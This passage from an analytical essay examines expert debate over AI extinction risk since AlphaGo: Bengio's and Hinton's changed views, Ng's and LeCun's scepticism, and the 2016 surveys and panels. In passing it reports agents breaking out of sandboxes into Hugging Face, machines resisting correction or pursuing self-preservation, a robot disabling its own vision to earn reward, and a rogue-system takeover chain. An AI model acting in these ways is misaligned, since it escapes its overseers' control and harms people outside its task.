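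Brundage then used the measurements to forecast the match. The program had two seconds per move in DeepMind's tests but would have closer to five minutes in Seoul. He extended the relationship between graphics processors and Elo rating to cover the extra time and got a rating of around 3,500, about Lee's level, without counting any improvement in the program itself. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning and said before the match that a win should make people more confident that deep reinforcement learning would keep improving with more hardware. AlphaGo won, but DeepMind had also improved the program since October, so we can't tell from the result how much was due to the extra computing and how much to the better program.

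He also asked whether people should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant that had learned from the company's massive datasets and was highly competent with language, a question he found difficult to answer. Within several years companies had built such assistants, largely by training bigger networks on more text. His observation about computing power was a better guide to the following decade than his reasons for discounting the surprise.

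### Who changed their minds

On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence on the website of the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Selman signed it, as did Hassabis and David Silver, the lead author of DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also signed, but LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for their work on neural networks, did not. Russell had long held the view it expressed, while Hinton and Bengio had recently come to it. Critics replied that the statement distracted from harms AI was already causing, and that companies benefited when the public thought their products were that powerful. The signatures do not show how likely or how near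 each signer thought extinction was.

Bengio explained his change in a 2023 interview with D'Agostino, *'AI Godfather' Yoshua Bengio*. He had been reading about existential risk for at least ten years and took Russell's 2019 book seriously as a technical matter, but he thought the danger was far off and carried on with his work. Over the winter of 2022–23 he concluded that people could lose control of AI much earlier than he had projected. In July 2023 he told US senators that human-level AI, which he and other leading researchers had thought decades or even centuries away, might be only a few years or decades off. He already knew the argument for the risk in 2016, and he changed his behaviour because he came to expect the danger sooner.

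By 2025, Bengio was describing very intelligent machines with self-preservation goals as "a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us" (*A ‘Godfather of AI’ Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, The Wall Street Journal). He now wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He told CBS News that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

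Hinton also shortened his timetable. He used to say it would take decades for machines to become smarter than people, but he no longer rules out less than ten years, according to the Israeli news site Srugim's *"אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*. He left Google in 2023 and has been giving public warnings since. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. In the same interview he said that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. In 2016 he worried about people misusing AI as a tool, and he now also fears that the machine itself might want to get rid of people.

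Yudkowsky is no less worried now. He and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he refuses to put a percentage on the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

LeCun, who now runs the company AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The three laureates drew very different conclusions from a July 2026 incident in which agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Bengio called such autonomous action the central threat in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. Hinton compared the break-in to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and said that AI's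 Chernobyl was still to come, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell's warning was about machines that do exactly what they are asked, but in ways their owners never intended. He and LeCun differ mainly over whether ordinary engineering can contain such a machine once it is very capable.

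LeCun also still thinks current AI lacks something essential. In September 2026 he said in Paris that language models were "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He wants systems that build an internal model of the physical world and use it to predict what will happen next. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul the following month, arguing that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and dominate people. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, similarly told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that it was very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate.

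In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The software exception matters a great deal if the worry is about agents that break into other people's computers. If he is right that language models lack a main ingredient of human-like AI, that is a reason to expect such AI later. It is not evidence that the AI will be safe once somebody adds the ingredient, as his own company is trying to do.

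## Andrew Ng's argument against worrying about extinction

Andrew Ng's reasons for not worrying about extinction had little to do with AlphaGo. He was giving them in 2015, and he gave them again at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day of the program's first win over Lee. Ng was Baidu's chief scientist, taught at Stanford and had co-founded the online education company Coursera. Reporters usually quoted one line of his, that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but there was a longer argument behind it. Pieced together from what he said and wrote between 2015 and 2017, it goes like this:

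1. Almost all the value of AI comes from supervised learning, and the supply of labelled data limits what supervised learning can do.
2. No realistic path leads from AI of that kind to a threat to humanity.
3. A breakthrough in some other kind of learning could change this, but nobody can predict when one will come.
4. So nobody can do useful work on the problem now.
5. Meanwhile the fear does harm, because it leads policymakers to misallocate resources and hides the problem of job displacement.

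Much of this comes from *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer Ng wrote on Quora that HuffPost republished in early 2016. The claim that useful work is impossible comes from a 2015 interview, which *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"). The charge about hiding job displacement comes from a talk at Stanford that Lynch (2017) wrote up for the university's business school.

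In San Francisco, Ng admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). He did not object to a committee studying the matter, but said "I don't want to be on it".

### What the Mars comparison assumes

Ng explained the comparison in the 2015 interview by saying that hundreds of years from now people may have colonised Mars, and settlers there may be dying of pollution. That would be a pressing problem, but he thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

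This is persuasive because overpopulation on Mars is a long way off and can't happen until after events that everyone would notice, such as the first landing. It would also build up slowly. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 2% a year would take about 350 years to reach a million, and anybody could count the settlers along the way. If the colony got too crowded, the settlers could still build more housing or have fewer children.

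All of this is in dispute for AI. Researchers disagreed about how far off general AI was, Brundage thought a program might pass human level in one leap, and Russell argued that a capable machine would have an incentive to resist correction. Ng's comparison vividly expresses his view, but someone who doubts that view has no reason to accept the comparison.

Companies also spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, while nobody is spending money to overcrowd Mars. Russell made this point in his 2019 book and proposed a different comparison, a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

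### 1. Labelled data as the limit

People usually have to label the data for supervised learning. At ten seconds per email, marking a million emails as spam or not spam would take one person nearly 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Ng's claim was a fair description of commercial AI in 2016.

AlphaGo was already an exception, because the rules of Go determined who won each of its self-play games, so nobody had to label them. Higginbotham reports, apparently from Ng's talk, that the kinds of learning behind the Go result were coming and should be even more powerful. On Quora, Ng said he was excited by unsupervised learning because it can use far more data.

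He was right to be. Developers of language models now begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. The training procedure compares each guess with the word that follows and makes that word more probable next time. A 1,000-word article provides 999 training examples without anyone labeling it.

Pretraining is mathematically still supervised learning, with the next word as the label. Ng's argument still fails, because his point was that labels are scarce, and pretraining takes its labels from the text without anyone having to add them.

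The change took only a few years. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) reminded US senators that GPT-2, the most advanced model of 2019, could not reliably count to ten. Ng's statement to the same forum in December 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, listed things AI was already useful for, including tutoring students, copyediting and helping people brainstorm, without mentioning labelled data.

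### 2. No realistic path to a threat

Ng wrote on Quora that he did not see "any realistic path to AI threatening humanity". The weight of this claim depends on which paths he had considered. He usually talked about evil killer robots, and at Stanford he said that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", which might take hundreds or thousands of years if it happened at all. But Russell's argument about incomplete objectives doesn't require AI to be sentient or evil, and Ng didn't address it in his remarks from these years.

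People in the LessWrong discussion noticed the same thing. One wrote that AIs neither turn evil nor deviate from their programming, and that the trouble comes when the programming deviates from what the programmers value. Another sided with Ng, writing that every technology brings safety problems, and that people should not have stopped using fire until somebody proved it safe just because it burned some of them. Someone else replied that fire does not improve its own functioning.

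Ng's inference from present AI to future AI is also weak. The limits of AI in 2016 were a good reason to think that it was harmless at the time, and hardly any researcher disputed that. But to draw conclusions about later systems, Ng had to assume that they would have similar limits, and the only limit he explained on Quora was the shortage of labeled data.

That limit and some others no longer apply to today's agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Ng discussed the incident in New Delhi that October. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he said that "these are engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents much more seriously afterwards. He compared AI to aviation, where nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly but engineers have made flying very safe by repeatedly finding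 and fixing problems.

Aviation is a much better comparison than Mars, because it concerns a dangerous technology that people already use. But the comparison works only when people survive the failures. Investigators can study a crash and improve the next aircraft because the crash leaves nearly everyone in the world unharmed. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell traced the danger partly to the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). If a failure is irreversible, nobody can fix the next version. The Hugging Face incident was not irreversible. It is good evidence that agents can do damage outside the company that built them, but much weaker evidence that they could ever kill everyone.

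### 3. Breakthroughs that nobody can predict

Ng wrote that everyone in the field hoped for a breakthrough, but "none of us can predict when there will be one". This doesn't fit well with his suggestion that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, because someone who can't predict breakthroughs can't rule out an early one.

Dafoe and Russell made a similar point with the story of Rutherford and Szilard in a reply to Oren Etzioni, another sceptical AI researcher. Rutherford saw no way to harness nuclear energy, Szilard found one the next day, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years.

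To be confident of a long delay, a person would have to believe that the crucial breakthrough is very unlikely in any given year. If the chance were 1% every year, the wait would be as likely as not to last more than 69 years, but there would still be a 22% chance of the breakthrough coming within 25. To be 95% sure of waiting at least a century, a person would have to put the yearly chance at no more than about 1 in 2,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know the chance is that low when the breakthrough can't be predicted. A commenter on LessWrong attributed much the same view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works: because the date is uncertain, we should not be confident of having all the time we need.

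OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than six years after Ng's Stanford talk. The obstacle he had described most specifically was gone within a few years, and he had been right that nobody could say when that would happen. This doesn't refute his longer forecast, which was about machines becoming sentient or evil.

### 4. Whether early work could be useful

Ng said in 2015 that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, but he was talking about how to use his own time. One person on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI, thought the statement was accurate even for somebody who had looked into the issue. The stronger claim, that nobody could do anything useful, doesn't follow from not knowing when dangerous AI might arrive. Engineers don't know when the next earthquake will hit a city, but they can strengthen its bridges because they know what earthquakes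 do to bridges. In 2016 the harder problem was that nobody knew what a dangerous AI system would look like.

Dafoe and Russell argued that distance in time is not enough to dismiss a risk. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and they replied that by this logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Their point is valid, but climate change is an easier case for acting early, because scientists know what causes the warming and each year of delay adds more carbon dioxide to the air. The value of starting early on AI depends on whether researchers could find something useful to do.

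They found some within months. Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. Several of them worked at Google Brain, which Ng had helped to start, and Ng had worked with Dario Amodei earlier in Amodei's career, as Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, mentions. The paper described five problems that researchers could study in existing systems, with a cleaning robot as the running example:

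- The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.
- People cannot check every decision it makes, so it has to behave well with only occasional feedback.
- It should not learn about electrical sockets by putting a wet mop in one.
- Habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

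The vase in this example corresponds to the river in the factory example. Researchers could start working on this problem without knowing when superintelligence would arrive.

Some of the work soon had practical uses. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked better. Companies later used the same technique to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Russell's work on the problem was more theoretical. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told senators that his research had focused for the past decade on how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves.

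Ng's 2015 comparison was meant to show that work on the danger had to wait, but ordinary engineering on small systems turned out to be one way to start. Ng could reply, with some justification, that training a robot with human feedback is ordinary engineering, which he has always supported, and that most of the progress came once researchers had capable systems to try the method on.

The early start has not solved the problem. Christiano had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to try to reduce that risk.

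### 5. Whether the fear distracts from present harms

Ng's final complaint was that fear of extinction diverted resources and attention from other problems, which would matter even if extinction were a real possibility. He wrote on Quora that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom, and he told the Stanford audience that the hype served to whitewash job displacement, which he considered a much more serious issue. He gave no examples of misspent resources.

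Many critics made similar claims after 2022, when concern about extinction became much more prominent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructed the claim as a formal argument. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies frame that debate around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI, and that these effects distract from the harm AI is doing today.

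Swoboda and colleagues found the causal links unproven. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the alarm. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute and has an interest in the answer, but readers can easily check the reasoning.

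The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. Caring about both seems easy enough for an individual, but it is harder for a legislature. Ng told the Senate that Congress and the White House have limited capacity for dealing with AI.

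Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would read alike. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

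Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This is evidence against the idea that concern about existential risk comes at the expense of concern about immediate harms.

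One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. With the correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate the result. Its difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain. In every group in that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

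This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias, misinformation or jobs. It is much less informative about Ng's original claim, which was about policymakers. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about every risk at once, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. A single online session also can't show the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the study as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

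There is a little evidence about lawmakers. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers loss of control as well as cyber capabilities, disinformation and major accidents in critical sectors. The EU evidently put both kinds of risk into the same law, though we can't tell from this how much time it would otherwise have spent on the nearer ones.

Ng no longer makes the claim about jobs in its original form. In a 2026 letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI, he wrote that there would be "no AI jobpocalypse". He now regards warnings of mass job loss as another kind of hype.

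### Ng's position since 2023

The Statement on AI Risk led Ng to look at the question again. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers from June 2023, he wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, so he promised to talk to people who were worried.

He did so, but they didn't convince him. In his letter that October in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng wrote that they had mentioned bad actors using AI to make a bioweapon, and AI inadvertently driving humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He wrote that he couldn't prove AI would not kill everyone, but he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens to do so.

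The complaint is partly fair. A beginner playing Go against Lee Sedol can be sure of losing without knowing how, and a warning about superintelligence can be vague for the same reason. But the beginner knows that Lee exists and is trying to win. Ng doubts that AI will ever be a comparable opponent, and a general warning about clever opponents gives him no reason to change his mind.

In December, Ng gave the Senate a more precise argument, splitting an AI takeover into three steps and estimating the chance of each over the next 100 years. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other leading systems fail to identify and stop it at less than 1 in 100, and gave the same estimate for the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a chance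 of less than 1 in 10 million.

Ng called this a hypothetical calculation with debatable assumptions, meant to illustrate a method. The method is good because it lets other people say which number they disagree with. They are most likely to dispute the second. Each number has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened, and if the leading systems all come from similar training, a fault that makes one go rogue may well be present in the others. Suppose the others have a 50% chance of failing to stop it, and a system able to get past them has a 10% chance of finding the means. With Ng's own figure for the first step, the total is then 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his estimate. These alternatives are invented too, and the gap between the two totals shows how little anyone can conclude from a final figure without evidence for the steps. For comparison, NDTV Profit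 reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade.

Ng wanted the senators to regulate applications such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and to require more transparency from platforms with many users. He opposed rules based on the size of a model, which he compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He also wanted government agencies to have enough money to study catastrophic scenarios and estimate their probabilities.

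Since then he has focused more on the motives of the people giving the warnings. He argues that big companies talk up the danger to get rules that would burden competitors who give their models away, and to persuade investors that their technology is powerful. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from March 2026, he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He worried that exaggerated fear could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear power. He blames that fear of nuclear power for millions of premature deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources.

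In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and other warnings followed. Ng then told Bloomberg TV that extinction fears were "much more science fiction than science". NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he called the warnings a "wave of PR" but granted that AI brought real risks, including in cybersecurity. Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting on the posts that followed Coxon's found people imitating one another and no sign of a coordinated campaign.

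AI companies have commercial motives, which are a good reason to be careful with what they say about their own products. Those motives explain less about Hinton, who left Google before he began his public warnings, or about employees who resign. Ng also has interests, as an investor in AI companies and a seller of AI courses. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch in 2024, he listed the incentives for spreading fear, then wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should carry the most weight. By that standard, the three numbers he gave the Senate are a better reply to Hinton and Bengio than anything he has said about publicity.

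## What surveys and expert panels of 2016 show about catastrophic risk

Ng and Russell were prominent researchers with opposite views about extinction, but quoting them can't show which view had more support in the field. Three surveys from the years around AlphaGo's win give a better idea. Their questions were about machines far more capable than AlphaGo, and none asked whether AlphaGo itself was dangerous, so the answers mainly show whether researchers thought some future AI system could cause a catastrophe.

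### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey carried out between November 2012 and May 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied. The survey concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist some day and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave 18% to an extremely bad outcome and another 13% to one that was bad on balance.

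The average hides large differences between the four groups in the sample:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Average for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at two conferences on general AI, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |

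The overall figure of 18% is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general, because people who travel to a conference on general AI have usually already decided that it is possible and important. These conferences supplied 42% of the replies but only 20% of the people approached. If all four groups had replied at the same rate and each group's average answer had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 12%. The most cited authors and the Greek researchers, whom Müller and Bostrom call the technical groups, together averaged about 7%.

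The 8% figure is an average of 29 answers, so a few people could have raised it substantially. For example, the average would be about 8% if twenty-five people answered 2% and four answered 45%.

The invitation may also have kept some sceptics away. The letter to the most cited authors said that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book with "Dangers" in its subtitle. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies. They compared only the dates these three gave for HLMI, so the check doesn't show whether people who saw no danger were less likely to respond.

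Researchers had long disagreed about this. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, described in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

### A poll about dates, and the argument over it

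Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and commissioned his own. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous poll on his behalf. Fellows are people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its only question was when "we will achieve" it.

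Eighty fellows replied, or 41%, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Nobody expected superintelligence within 10 years. Six people (7.5%) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) expected it in more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) answered "never".

Etzioni presented these results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that he combined the last two answers to say that 92% of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. One fellow commented, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

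Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni was now counting him among the unworried. Bostrom's view would also have fitted that answer, because he thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. They wrote that the same loose reasoning could have supported a headline saying 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

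They also argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take over 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level machines, so it was unsurprising that most fellows gave a late date for something more advanced. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, said a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had also found the results similar.

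Dafoe and Russell's argument was weaker when they cited Müller and Bostrom's data as proof that experts were worried. They pointed out that more than half of the most cited authors who replied had put at least a 15% chance on a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. That could be as few as 15 people. The 15% also covers outcomes that are bad on balance but would not threaten humanity's existence, such as a permanent rise in inequality.

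Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He thought everyone agreed that they should avoid personal attacks, that they should judge the risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details and that "time will tell". He did not explain how a question about dates could show that experts saw no threat. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, so he and Russell were closer than the headlines suggested and disagreed mostly about whether a danger that far away deserved attention now.

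Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, because a fellow who answered "more than 25 years" might have been terrified or completely relaxed. But if none of the 80 experienced researchers polled in the month of the match expected superintelligence within ten years, few of them can have thought AlphaGo was about to become superintelligent.

### The survey that followed the match

The best evidence from 2016 comes from a larger survey that started seven weeks after Lee's last game. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, and respondents were paid for about 12 minutes of their time.

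According to the blog Slate Star Codex, this sample, unlike Bostrom's, was a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, with a median of six years, and the sample covered only machine learning, not all of AI.

Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their question about its effects was otherwise nearly the same. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

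### What a median of 5% means

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, and at least half gave 5% or less. A median of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expected a disaster, or that researchers agreed on 5%. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5%, though one of them sees no risk and another thinks disaster more likely than not. Answers of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% have the same median. The survey's five medians add up to only 80% because each comes from a separate list of answers, and no one person need have given all five.

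Müller and Bostrom's 18% was a mean, which a few very high answers can raise a great deal, while the 5% was a median. The difference between them therefore does not show that concern had fallen since 2013.

Extinction was only an example in the wording of the worst outcome, so a respondent could give that outcome 5% while thinking of a permanent dictatorship. The figure is therefore not a 5% chance that everyone dies, though many of the outcomes respondents had in mind were probably existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition.

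The condition that HLMI exists matters just as much, because respondents were asked how likely a terrible outcome would be if somebody eventually built machines that beat people at every task. A respondent's estimate of the overall risk from HLMI is that answer multiplied by the chance that HLMI is ever built. A sceptic who gave HLMI a 10% chance of ever existing and answered 5% would put the overall risk at 0.5%. Somebody who also answered 5% but gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, in line with the survey's combined forecast, would put the risk from HLMI built in that period at 2.5%, provided they thought the date did not affect the danger.

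The condition also excludes some dangers, such as deaths from a virus that terrorists designed with a much less capable AI. Respondents who answered 5% were not assigning that risk to AlphaGo, which was far from doing every task better than people.

Even with these qualifications, the result shows that some AI researchers, and not only outsiders, worried about catastrophe. The typical respondent expected HLMI to do more good than harm but still put the risk of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 5%, which is very high by the standards of most technologies.

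Respondents were less convinced of Yudkowsky's view that the danger would arrive suddenly. If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were achieved, their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years. When asked whether AI doing its own research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, 29% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely.

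### Russell's argument and the case for working on it

The same survey tested Russell's argument directly. Respondents read an excerpt, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces, and said whether it pointed to an important problem:

- 11% said it was not a real problem.
- 19% said it was real but not important.
- 31% called it moderately important.
- 34% called it very important.
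- 5% put it among the most important problems in the field.

Overall, 70% of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, and 39% thought it more than moderately important. They also rated how valuable it was to work on the problem "today", compared with other problems in AI. Of these respondents, 63% said it was less or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable and 8% said more valuable.

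AI Impacts described these results as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of arguments for AI safety. That seems fair for the premises. It is generous for the conclusions if they mean that researchers should start work on Russell's problem now, because most respondents preferred to work on something else.

Most respondents accepted that Russell had described a real problem, but most also seem to have agreed with Ng that the time was better spent on other work. The survey doesn't record why. Some may have thought HLMI was too far off, and others may have expected ordinary engineering to solve the problem. Only 26% rated it easier than other problems in AI, while 33% rated it harder and 42% about as hard.

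Support was stronger for safety research in general. About 47% wanted society to give it more priority, 41% wanted no change and 11% wanted less. (The text of the 2017 paper gives the first figure as 48%.) The broad definition included research on existential risk, but also research on making machine learning easier for people to interpret and policy research on spreading the benefits of AI, so a researcher could want more of it without fearing extinction. Very few people worked on the subject in 2016, so a researcher could also want the field to grow and still rank Russell's problem below most others in AI.

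Many respondents thought worried people had misunderstood AI. Of the 74 who described the most important misunderstanding, 13 said people underestimated how far away human-level AI was at the current rate, and 11 said people wrongly imagined AI controlling humans or fighting them. Only two said people thought strong AI was further off than it was.

### The people who did not answer

Since 79% of the people contacted did not take part, their views could easily change the result. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents (more than the 352 in their main count) and a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. The respondents had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations, about 2,700 compared with 4,500. Women made up 5% of the respondents and 10% of the nonrespondents.

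Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which is a bit generous, as chance would rarely produce gaps of this size and the typical non-respondent was noticeably more established. Grace's team found no link between respondents' seniority or citations and the dates they gave for HLMI, which is some reassurance. The team did not publish the same test for the 2016 question about catastrophe, but in the 2023 survey seniority had little effect on answers to that question.

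Comparisons of this kind can't detect a difference in opinion between two people with similar careers. Suppose half of the 352 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, but only a third of the other 1,282 researchers would have done so. Then about 600 of the 1,634, or 37%, would have given 5% or more, and the median for the whole group would have been below 5%. There is no evidence that this happened. The vague invitation made it less likely, because people could not use their views on extinction to decide whether to reply.

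### The Stanford and White House panels

Two groups of experts also published joint reports that autumn, both more reassuring in tone than the survey. In September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) issued its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The computer scientist Peter Stone chaired the panel. Its members included Etzioni and Brynjolfsson, the economist Conn had interviewed, so the panel's report was not entirely independent of the other evidence.

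The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to in the near future. It also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. The panel's task was to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, so it addressed whether the threat was imminent and did not estimate the long-run risk.

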